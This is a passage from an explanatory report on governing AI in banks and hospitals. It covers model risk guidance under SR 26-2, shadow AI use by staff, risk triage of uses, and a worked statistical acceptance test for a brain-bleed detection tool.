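"Effective challenge" means critical analysis by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. The idea would also work in the hospital. A physicist who reports to the doctor who championed the brain-bleed tool may have the expertise but lack the independence. A statistician from a nearby university may have both and still be unable to delay the launch. The hospital could fix this by having the statistician report to someone who can delay it.

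Validation under SR 26-2 has three components. Suppose a bank has built a model to estimate how many new mortgage customers will default.

Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design. The validator examines the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. If all the data came from years of low interest rates, the validator would ask why the bank expects the model to work when rates are high.

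Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the model predicted that 2 per cent of borrowers would default within two years and 3 per cent did, defaults were 50 per cent higher than the bank expected. The bank would compare that gap with the limit it had set and consider whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. If the bank began lending to many more self-employed people, it would need to check whether the model suited them, rather than wait two years to see how many defaulted.

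The balance between these components depends on how soon outcomes are known. The bank has to rely heavily on conceptual soundness because its outcomes take years to arrive. The hospital usually has a radiologist's report the same day, so it can learn much more from outcomes, which helps because it may know little about the supplier's design. Banks that buy models face the same difficulty. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data or methods, but still describes understanding a bought model's design, development data and performance as sound practice.

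A bank normally validates a model before first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Internal audit judges whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, generally without repeating the validation.

The regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may matter to smaller ones with unusually many or complex models. It is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism simply for failing to follow it. The law firm Davis Polk describes this as a deliberate change, since examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. Regulators can still act if poor model risk management leads to a breach of the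 law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

### The gap for generative and agentic AI in banks

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions with some independence) because, the regulators say, both are new and changing quickly. A traditional statistical model that predicts loan defaults is therefore covered, but an AI assistant that drafts letters to borrowers is not. The bank must decide on controls for the assistant under its own governance practices. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the exclusion for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns themselves, especially about agents. Another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks are still obliged to deal with the risks.

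Alongside the April guidance, the OCC (2026) announced that the regulators planned to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to banks' use of AI. By December 2026 there was no sign that they had done so. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) concerns a separate consultation on the risks of relying on outside suppliers. That consultation may matter to banks that buy AI.

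The OCC has partly filled the gap on its own. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, is a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI, mainly generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests classifying a use by the potential consequences of failure, how much agency the bank hands over and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC's method covers both, whereas SR 26-2 would exclude the first because it only follows rules and the second because it is generative.

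The framework distinguishes between human control in which a person approves each output or action before it takes effect and control in which a person watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Banks can still use it to see what an examiner may ask.

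Smaller banks may also face questions about their AI use. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, most of which are far below the $30 billion mark.

### What each programme leaves to the adopter

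| | Radiology | Hospitals | Banking (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Each imaging tool and the practice that uses it | The organisation's management of all its health AI | Quantitative models, except generative and agentic AI |
| Before use | Local test against measures agreed beforehand | Questions to the supplier; suitable tuning or testing on local data | Validation, with rigour that depends on materiality |
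| After deployment | Periodic reports, override logs, registry, authority to withdraw | Monitoring according to risk; confidential incident reports | Outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring |
| Left to the adopter | Thresholds, sample sizes and most stop rules | Test methods, thresholds and the frequency of checks | Materiality ratings, thresholds and all controls for excluded AI |
| Outside scrutiny | Recognition based on the site's attestation | Optional certification of the organisation | Examiners, who cannot enforce the guidance itself |

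None of the programmes sets a pass mark, so adopters must still decide for themselves whether a test result is good enough, a gap Srivastava identified in the general standards. The radiology parameter narrows this gap most, because a practice that has fixed its measures in advance cannot easily lower its expectations after a disappointing test. An assessor can check that the measures came first by comparing the dates of the protocol and the results.

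In banking, the most important choice may be how to rate a model's materiality, which is decided before any testing. A bank that rates a model as immaterial avoids most of the assurance work, so an assessor should first look at the ratings, and especially at who made them. Hospitals make a similar choice when they decide which tools are close enough to patient care to need frequent checks.

The hospital in the example could combine the programmes. The radiology steps would suit the brain-bleed tool, and the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance would help with other AI tools that no specialist society covers. The hospital could also adopt effective challenge from banking, and make sure that at least one person who examines the tool has the power to stop it.

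### Arguments for and against voluntary schemes

Joint Commission and CHAI argue that voluntary reporting of safety events avoids a regulatory burden that could stifle innovation. They also expect confidentiality to help, since hospitals can share what went wrong without revealing their identity or their patients' data. This seems plausible for near misses, which a hospital might otherwise keep quiet. But nobody can use voluntary reports to work out how often a tool fails. Ten reports of missed bleeds might cover all the cases or a small fraction of them, and a tool with no reports may have users who don't report failures.

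Experience with SR 11-7 somewhat supports flexible guidance. According to Davis Polk, many considered it too prescriptive yet unclear in key areas. A bank that has to satisfy an examiner on every detail may end up documenting minor models when it should be working on important ones. A professional society can also draw on people who know the work and revise its advice as tools change. The ACR reviews its parameters at least every five years, though it will probably need to review those for AI much sooner.

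The main objection is that participation is voluntary, and the organisations that most need help may be the most likely to decline. A well-staffed hospital can earn a certificate for work it was already doing, while one with no AI expertise carries on as before. Self-attestation is also reliable only if participating sites complete it honestly and carefully.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with growing AI-enabled risks.

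Ignoring voluntary guidance can have consequences. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three top US regulators, among them the Federal Reserve, have been questioning banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. In medicine, the American College of Radiology states that its parameters do not set a legal standard of care and cautions against using them in litigation. But it also cites a 2003 Arizona case in which a concurring opinion described such guidelines as useful in determining what care a patient was owed, so a hospital that departs from the parameter would be wise to record its reasons.

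An organisation can also make voluntary steps binding on itself and its suppliers. The hospital's board could require a local acceptance test before any imaging tool goes live, and the contract for the brain-bleed tool could make payment depend on passing that test.

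## Writing usage guidance and deciding which uses need evaluation

Work on the first layer starts with finding out which AI tools staff already use. The hospital's board can require a local test before any imaging tool goes live, but that rule has no effect on a tool nobody has reported. Once the hospital knows what staff use, it can write rules for those uses and set up triage to decide which of them need their own evaluation.

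### Listing the tools and uses already present

Purchase records will miss much of the AI that staff use. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 70 per cent used free public tools and 42 per cent used tools from their employer. More than half said they had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing that they used it.

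Health care has the same problem. Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 518 health professionals in December 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 17 per cent had used an unauthorised tool, and one in ten respondents had used one for direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer sells AI tools to hospitals, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. But half of the respondents pointed to a need for faster workflows, which suggests that a hospital should look first at the tasks staff find slowest.

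Because people hide this kind of use, often called "shadow AI", the hospital needs several sources of information. It can check expense claims and network logs, ask suppliers which products now contain AI, and run an anonymous survey, and it should promise not to punish honest answers. Staff may also be unsure which product they are using. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, written for Australian Government staff, points out that Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace product while Microsoft Copilot is a public one.

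NIST suggests that one person or team maintain an inventory containing system documentation, incident response plans and contact names. NIST prefers that the inventory cover every system, since a partial one may be much less useful. The radiology practice parameter requires an inventory of imaging tools, which would give the hospital a starting point.

The list should cover uses as well as tools, because staff can use one chatbot for a dozen purposes. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency expects agencies to treat each use separately under the government's AI policy, with its own owner and, where the policy applies, its own entry in a register. The Department of Finance (2026) released a list of its 34 uses active on 31 May 2026, which range from transcribing technical meetings to identifying fiscal risks. The list gives the owner's grade and the approval date for each use. It shows outsiders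 that someone senior is responsible for every use, but they would need the underlying files to learn what data each use involves or who checks the output.

### Writing rules that someone can check

The same department's staff guidance, released under freedom of information law, is a useful specimen because it contains both precise rules and vague ones.

The Department of Finance's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* divides the department's AI uses into three groups. Low-risk uses, such as drafting emails that contain no sensitive information, have standing approval. For any other use, staff must complete the Australian impact assessment and register the use. The department refuses any use that still carries a medium or high risk after safeguards. A hospital could copy the rules for the first two groups but probably not the third, because most tools that affect diagnosis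 carry some remaining risk, which the hospital has to weigh against the risk of working without them.

IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* explains that the sensitivity of the data determines which tool staff may use. They may enter only non-sensitive information into public chatbots. With the full Copilot licence, they may use sensitive and protected information for a registered use in "work mode", but not in "web mode". A rule that named only the product would therefore be too loose, because it would also allow this information in web mode.

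*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Data rules address the risk of such leaks, but they don't prevent errors. A chatbot can summarise a published guideline without leaking anything and still get a dose wrong, so the guidance also has to specify what a person must check.

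The Department of Finance's guidance is weaker where compliance can't be checked. It tells staff to review all AI outputs and to consider "fairness, human dignity and inclusion from the start", but no manager could establish whether someone had considered human dignity. The disclosure rule is better. Staff must disclose AI use when, for example, no subject expert has reviewed the content, but not for routine drafting that a staff member has reviewed and approved. An assessor could take ten documents and check whether staff had followed this rule.

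The hospital can write its own rules in this second way, specifying who checks, what they check and what evidence they leave. For letters to patients, it might require the clinician who saw the patient to compare every medicine, dose and date in the draft with the record, correct any errors, and sign an entry confirming that they have done so.

The department requires staff who plan to use AI to take a general course, and encourages them to practise in a secure environment. They should then ask their managers which tasks are off limits and which uses their team has approved. A hospital should include this conversation with managers too, because a general course can't cover what a ward clerk should do with a discharge letter.

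The guidance also needs an owner with the authority to change it, and staff need somewhere to report problems. The department gives separate contacts for general questions, procurement, security and privacy, and keeps a register of AI feedback and incidents. For clinical errors, the hospital would do better to add AI as a possible cause in the incident system that staff already know how to use.

### Whether policies and training change behaviour

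The evidence that guidance works is thin, and some of it looks discouraging. In the 47-country survey, 44 per cent of employees who used AI said they had broken their organisation's rules on it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that such behaviour, which includes uploading company information to public tools, was most common where employers had banned generative AI:

| Employer's position on generative AI, according to the employee | Share reporting such behaviour |
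|---|---|
| Banned it | 67% |
| Had a policy guiding its use | 56% |
| Had no policy | 33% |
| Employee did not know | 38% |

These figures do not show that policies cause rule-breaking. Employees can only break a policy if one exists, and employers may write policies because staff are already misusing the tools. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* says that restrictive policies push use out of sight. The survey is consistent with that view but can't confirm it, and a ban doesn't prove that staff have stopped using the tools.

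*Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) reports a survey of people who use ChatGPT at work. Those whose organisations had a policy knew somewhat more about how ChatGPT stores and processes data, though the link was weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.15, where 0 means no link). Among people without a policy, those with stronger privacy concerns used ChatGPT less often and for fewer tasks. The survey found no such link among the 103 people with a policy. Perhaps staff with a policy stop relying on their own caution, in which case a badly written policy could do more harm than it appears to. But the group was small, so the survey may have missed a link.

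Training can at least raise people's confidence in their knowledge of AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), researchers recruited 313 US adults online and had some of them play the part of a language model to learn how one works. The trained group rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. These ratings don't show whether the trained participants would check a draft letter more carefully a month later.

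None of these studies measured what staff did before and after their employer introduced a policy or a course. The hospital can measure this itself on a small scale, for example by counting attempts to upload patient data to public chatbots in the month before training and in each of the three months after it.

### Criteria for triage

*A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large US health system triages AI tools. The leader who wants a tool fills in a form that states the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits, the worst case and the existing evidence. A reviewer then applies ten screening questions about topics such as harm, sensitive data, and whether the tool supports diagnosis or treatment. A use that passes all ten is low-risk. Any other use gets an in-depth review, which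 rates it moderate or high risk unless the discussion resolves the original concern. High-risk uses go to a committee that can approve them with conditions, limit them to a pilot or research study, or refuse them.

A smaller organisation can get most of the benefit from four criteria:

- how severe the worst plausible harm is, and whether anyone could reverse it
- how many people the use affects
- how much the system does without a person's approval
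- whether a person can check the output, with the time and information actually available.

People disagree about how to combine the answers. NIST describes a common approach in which an organisation multiplies impact by likelihood to get a risk score. Suppose the hospital rates both from 1 to 5. A tool that could very rarely contribute to a death scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a tool that constantly misplaces commas scores 1 × 5 = 5. Wells and colleagues avoid composite scores partly because adding or weighting can similarly hide one important risk, and partly because the data for a reliable calculation rarely exist. They instead let a single serious answer raise the rating. This seems the better rule for triage, because missing a needed evaluation may harm a patient, while doing an unnecessary one takes some staff time.

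### Three cases

Suppose the hospital has three possible results: general guidance is enough, the use needs a short evaluation, or it needs a full one.

| | Summarising a public report | Drafting patient letters | Flagging brain bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | A misinformed colleague; easy to correct | A wrong dose; reversible only if someone notices in time | A delayed diagnosis; possibly death or disability |
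| People affected | A few staff | Thousands of patients a year | Every adult who has an emergency head scan |
| Autonomy | None | Drafts only; a clinician sends | Reorders the reading list by itself |
| Can a person check? | Yes, against the report | Yes, against the record, given time | Radiologists read every scan, but perhaps too late |
| Result | General guidance | Short evaluation | Full evaluation |

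In the first case, an administrator uses an approved chatbot to summarise a published guideline on head injuries before a meeting. Anyone who doubts the summary can check the original. Suppose the department then starts using the summary to decide which patients get a CT scan. The chatbot and the text are the same, but the use has moved to the top tier because an exception missing from the summary could affect every patient with a head injury. The simplest remedy would be to have a clinician write the protocol from the guideline itself.

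The letters need some testing even though a clinician checks each one. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) cites a study that found a hallucination rate of 1.5 per cent in AI-written clinical documentation. Of those hallucinations, 44 per cent were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The omission rate was 3.5 per cent, and 17 per cent of the omissions were serious. Omissions are harder to catch than hallucinations because the clinician has to notice something that isn't on the page. A short evaluation on old cases could count both kinds of error and measure how many of them clinicians catch.

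If the hospital later lets the assistant send letters without review, the use needs a full evaluation. Wells and colleagues rate automatic patient communication as high-risk where it could harm health. The hospital should also do a full evaluation if the assistant starts to propose follow-up dates and clerks book appointments from them. The assistant would then be helping to decide when patients are seen, even if a clinician still signs each letter.

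The brain-bleed tool goes straight to full evaluation because it affects diagnosis and changes the order in which scans are read before anyone has approved the change. In one of the in-depth questions in its process, the US health system gives radiology imaging as an example where local conditions may be similar enough to the developer's to make local validation unnecessary. The hospital shouldn't rely on that, because its scanner is ageing and the radiology profession advises testing locally.

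Even a top-tier use can change beyond what was approved. Suppose a hospital approved a tool to set the order in which scans are read, and night staff begin to leave unflagged scans until morning. The tool's flags then effectively determine which patients wait until the next day, and the hospital has to reopen the approval, as it would after other significant changes.

### When approval of a tool passes for approval of every use

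The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave its staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patient information. It did not classify either as high-impact, the category for which the federal memorandum M-25-21 requires testing and monitoring. Its AI leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility.

The VA Office of Inspector General examined 135 AI chat prompts that staff had shared with one another. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. The VA had classified another tool that drafts notes, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact and applied the required safeguards to it. The chat tool did similar work but received very different scrutiny, apparently because only the scribe was sold for that purpose. The inspectors rejected the comparison of chat tools to search engines because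 a chat tool produces new content that can end up in a patient's record.

In the VA leaders' favor, the same federal memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, and a full assessment of every prompt would be absurd. But the VA could have approved the chat tools for general office work and sent clinical notes to triage as a separate use. It has since agreed to consider whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to the chat tools. A hospital can check for the same problem by asking staff for their most useful prompts and comparing them with the uses in its register.

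### Triage by the person who wants the tool

The University of New South Wales's *AI Assurance Framework* relies on self-assessment by people who want to build or use an AI system. This is quick, and they usually know the task best, but they also want the system to be approved. The framework recommends that different people take responsibility for the use of the system's output, the project's results, technical performance and data, but dividing these responsibilities does not by itself make the rating independent.

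At the US health system, the data science team and the requesting leader agree the rating together, and their discussion can lead to a low-risk rating despite an initial concern. That may be right if the leader brings new facts. The hospital could have the requester supply the facts and someone else decide the tier. It could also keep the first set of answers alongside the final ones. Warning signs include ratings that fall after a meeting without new evidence, worst-case descriptions that mention only inconvenience, and a department whose requests never reach evaluation.

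### Reviewers without the time or means to check

Human review lowers the risk of an AI use only if reviewers are able to do it. UNSW gives the example of markers who have a fixed time for each student's work and must also detect improper AI use, which takes very close attention. It asks whether it is fair to require this without reconsidering the time allowed.

The hospital can calculate how long checking will take before it approves the letter assistant. If a clinic produces 120 letters a day and a proper check takes four minutes, checking takes eight hours. If the rota allows one hour, each letter gets 30 seconds. The hospital would have to find more time, use the assistant for fewer letters, or treat the letters as unchecked and move the use up a tier.

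Reviewers need access to the relevant records as much as they need time. A clerk who cannot open the medical record cannot check a dose. Logs that show approvals within a few seconds are a warning sign. A very low rate of corrections is harder to interpret, because it could mean good drafts or inattentive reviewers. The hospital can find out which by putting known errors into practice letters that never go to patients and counting how many the reviewers find.

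### Evidence that staff follow the guidance

A signed policy shows that somebody approved it, and a staff member's signature shows that they received it. Neither shows what happened on the ward, so an assessor needs records created during the work.

Training records are the easiest to test. The Department of Finance requires training before it grants access to its internal AI, so every account holder should be on the list of people who completed the course. If anyone is missing, the control failed. This check can confirm that people attended the training, but not that they understood it.

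Logs can show visits to public chatbots, blocked uploads and the use of approved tools. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests monitoring use, blocking uploads, displaying reminder screens and running software that detects sensitive data leaving the network. None of these will normally detect a doctor typing a patient's details into a personal phone on a mobile connection. If uploads from hospital computers fall sharply after a ban, an anonymous survey can help to show whether staff stopped or switched to their own devices.

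Spot checks test more directly whether clinicians follow the rule. An assessor could draw 20 AI-drafted letters at random and look for the clinician's signed comparison with the record. If all 20 have one, up to 14 per cent of all such letters could still lack one, at 95 per cent confidence. If 60 out of 60 have one, that limit falls to about 5 per cent. The assessor should also repeat the comparison for a few letters, since a clinician can sign without checking.

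All this depends on being able to find the letters. The VA had no way to identify records written with AI or to measure how widely staff used the chat tools for clinical work. The inspectors searched the VA's patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. The system had no AI category, and a safety manager might file a report by the patient's outcome without noting that a chat tool had played a part. After the inspectors raised the problem, the VA planned to add a category and teach staff to recognise such events. The hospital could avoid this gap by having the letter assistant mark each draft in the record. The marking would need to start on the first day, because nobody can reliably add the marks later.

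## Evaluating a defined use before deployment

After triaging its AI tools, the hospital assigned a full evaluation to its brain-bleed tool and a short one to its letter assistant. The suppliers have presumably tested both products already, but another test may still be useful, even for a hospital with few hours to spare, because several other medical AI tools that hospitals had bought performed differently when independent researchers tested them at new sites.

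### Why a supplier's figures may not hold locally

The best-known case is a model that predicts sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages organs. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers at Michigan Medicine tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and measured an AUROC of 0.63, according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, but only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight of them to find one case.

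Much of the gap came from the reference answer, the record of who had sepsis and when it began. Epic had used billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. An alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics can look accurate in a test and still not help the patient. One of the researchers told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

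Later results were mostly similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it during 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and measured AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the supplier's figures were fairly close to the independent results.

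Even so, the four health systems could not have used the same settings. The threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. Wong and colleagues also had to exclude 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases because the model cannot give a reliable score for patients who become septic within an hour of arrival and before a blood count is available. If they had counted these patients as missed, Michigan's sensitivity would have been about 42 per cent instead of 60.

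Tools for detecting brain bleeds have had similar problems. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial tool on 844 emergency head scans from a Danish hospital, 63 of which showed a bleed. The tool found 55 of them, a sensitivity of 87 per cent, close to the 90 per cent in its US clearance. But its specificity was 74 per cent, against 94 per cent in the clearance. At the Danish hospital's prevalence, the clearance figures imply that about 56 per cent of flags should have been right, but only 21 per cent were. Many false alarms came from thickened membranes and calcium deposits. Such deposits become more common with age, and the median patient was 67. The scans date from 2021 and the supplier has since released a version with better published results, so a hospital buying the tool today would need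 a new test.

*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports that the sensitivity of commercial tools was on average about 8 percentage points lower in clinical use than in validation studies. Scanner settings may explain part of such falls. Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested lung-nodule software and found that thicker image slices limited detection more than image noise did. This matters to a hospital whose older scanner may produce thicker slices than its newer one.

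Some tools do perform well outside the organisation that developed them. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, in another organisation's emergency departments and measured AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960. Patel and colleagues also found that Epic's index of patient deterioration scored 0.79 in outside studies, almost the same as Epic's own figure of 0.80. The hospital can't be sure from a brochure whether its brain-bleed tool will also perform well at a new site.

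### From a use statement to testable claims

The hospital starts with a use statement, a description of the defined use that is precise enough for two people to agree on whether a given scan falls within it. For the brain-bleed tool, it could write:

"Version 4.1, at its current alert setting, analyses CT head scans of adults from the emergency department's two scanners. It moves scans with a suspected bleed to the top of the reading list. A radiologist reads every scan. Nobody may treat the absence of a flag as a sign that there is no bleed."

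This statement leaves out children and the outpatient clinic, so the test results will not cover them. It also specifies the version and the alert setting.

The next step is to turn the statement into claims that a test could disprove. "The tool helps radiologists" is too vague to test, but it could be rewritten as "radiologists open scans with a bleed at least ten minutes sooner." *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends defining what a test measures, and what it leaves out, before running it. The guidance concerns language models, but this advice applies just as well to a scan reader.

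The choice of measure depends on the tool's intended use. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan in the Interpretation of Non-Contrast Head* (2026) describes a stroke tool with a specificity of 99.8 per cent and a sensitivity of 59.2 per cent. Its positive results were nearly always right, but it missed 82 strokes, so a hospital that looked only at false alarms would overrate it.

A model's measured performance also depends on the unit of counting. At MetroHealth, one of the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, Epic's second model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases when they counted each hospital encounter once. When they instead judged every score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, sensitivity was 37 per cent and the share of alerts that were right fell from 20 to 2 per cent. A supplier could truthfully quote either set of figures, so the hospital's claims should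 specify whether they count patients, scans or alerts.

### Fixing the acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion is a threshold that the hospital sets before testing and that the system must meet. The supplier's results are a poor guide to this threshold because they show what the tool achieved elsewhere, not what the hospital needs. The hospital would like the tool to catch at least 85 per cent of bleeds, but decides that 80 per cent is the minimum that would make it worth having. It might reasonably have set a higher minimum if radiologists were not also reading every scan.

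| Claim | Acceptance criterion | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flags enough bleeds | Lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity is above 80% | Offline |
| False alarms are tolerable | Upper end of the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is below 15% | Offline |
| Flags arrive in time | At least 98% of eligible scans have a result within five minutes | Silent running |
| Radiologists act on the flags | Median wait for scans with a bleed falls by at least ten minutes | Limited trial |
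| Other patients do not lose out | No more unflagged scans than before wait over an hour | Limited trial |

The first two criteria use a confidence interval, which gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the test result. If the tool finds a share p of n bleeds, the Wilson interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 95 per cent confidence, z is 1.96. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples. If the tool found 18 of 20 bleeds, this formula would give a range of 77 to 103 per cent, which includes impossible values above 100 per cent. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compares methods of calculating intervals for medical imaging AI and warns that some are unreliable in certain cases.

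The written protocol should specify how the confidence limit is calculated, because the choice of method can decide whether the tool passes. Suppose the tool finds 87 of 100 bleeds and the lower limit must be at least 80 per cent. The lower end of the usual two-sided interval is 79 per cent, so the tool fails. A one-sided 95 per cent bound, which gives only the lowest plausible value, is just over 80 per cent, so the tool passes. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) uses a one-sided bound to decide which cases a clinical agent may handle without review. Either method is defensible if the hospital chooses it before seeing the result.

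An interval can also extend across the threshold. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before deployment, therefore allows a result of "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. Its default thresholds are only starting points for each user to adjust. In one of its examples, a model fails a reliability test if the threshold is 0.05 and passes if it is 0.075, so anyone who could set the threshold after the test could decide whether the model passed.

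### Local scans and a reference answer

It's safer to test the tool on every eligible scan from a continuous period, including poor images. Searching the archive for clear examples would be the easiest way to collect 100 bleeds, but the tool would probably do better on those than on ordinary work. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage* (2026), a systematic review, rates the certainty of the published evidence as low, partly because of concerns about how studies selected their patients.

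If the emergency department takes 20 head scans a day, it would need the last 50 days of scans to reach 1,000, of which about 100 should show a bleed. The hospital should keep only each patient's first scan, because the formula assumes independent cases. It should also report how many scans the tool rejected. Antulov and colleagues left out 36 of 880 scans because of severe image faults or missing images, and a hospital that did the same would not learn how the tool behaves on such scans.

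To set the reference answer, two experienced radiologists could read each scan without seeing the tool's flags and settle any disagreements together. The two senior neuroradiologists in Denmark agreed on 842 of the 844 scans, so this method can be very consistent. Using the original reports instead would take less work, but would carry over any mistakes in them. If the hospital does this, the two radiologists could reread every scan where the tool's result differs from the report, plus a random sample of the rest to look for bleeds that both the tool and the original report missed.

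If the hospital wants to adjust the alert setting, it must do so with scans kept out of the final evaluation, and then keep the setting fixed. NAAIMES calls tuning a system on the data used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

### What the offline test shows

In the offline test, the tool analyses the stored scans without any connection to patient care. It finds 92 of the 100 bleeds, a sensitivity of 92 per cent, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval from about 85 to 96 per cent. The tool meets the criterion because the lower end of the interval is above 80 per cent, which required finding at least 88 bleeds.

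A tool with a true sensitivity of only 80 per cent would still pass, by finding at least 88 of 100 bleeds, about one time in forty. A good tool, with a true sensitivity of 90 per cent, would fail about one time in five, and the hospital could reduce that risk by collecting more scans.

The tool also flags 90 of the 900 scans without a bleed, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The interval is about 8 to 12 per cent, which meets the second criterion. Specificity is therefore 90 per cent, lower than the 95 per cent the hospital assumed when it first compared the emergency department with the outpatient clinic.

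This difference substantially lowers the share of flags that are correct. In the emergency department, where 10 per cent of scans show a bleed, 92 of the 182 flags are correct, or about 51 per cent, compared with the 67 per cent calculated earlier. In the clinic, where 2 per cent of scans show a bleed, 1,000 scans would produce about 18 correct flags and 98 false alarms, so about 16 per cent of flags would be correct instead of 27 per cent. The emergency department's result therefore does not apply to the clinic.

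Published results also need to be adjusted for prevalence. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports a test in which 62.7 per cent of scans showed a bleed, and acknowledges that this may have inflated the positive predictive value. A hospital can use the same formula as for the clinic to recalculate that value for its own prevalence.

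Whether 16 per cent is too low depends on how many false alarms the hospital would accept to reach one bleed sooner. Wells and colleagues suggest calculating the net benefit, which weighs correct flags against false ones. If the hospital would accept nine false alarms, each counts as one-ninth of a correct flag. Per 1,000 scans, the net benefit is then 92 − 90/9 = 82 in the emergency department and about 18 − 98/9 = 7 in the clinic. By this measure the tool still does some good in the clinic, but perhaps not enough to justify another licence and evaluation.

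### Results for subgroups

Twenty of the 100 bleeds come from the ageing scanner, and the tool finds 18 of them, or 90 per cent. The interval runs from about 70 to 97 per cent, so the true figure could be well below the 80 per cent minimum or comfortably above it, and the claim remains unresolved for this scanner. With only 20 bleeds, the tool would have had to find every one to pass. A tool with a true sensitivity of 92 per cent would do that only about one time in five.

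The hospital can search its archive for more bleeds from the old scanner. If the tool still found nine in ten, about 70 bleeds would be enough to raise the lower end of the interval above 80 per cent. Until then, the report should call the result "unresolved" and state that the tool found 18 of 20 bleeds, because readers could mistake 90 per cent alone for a pass.

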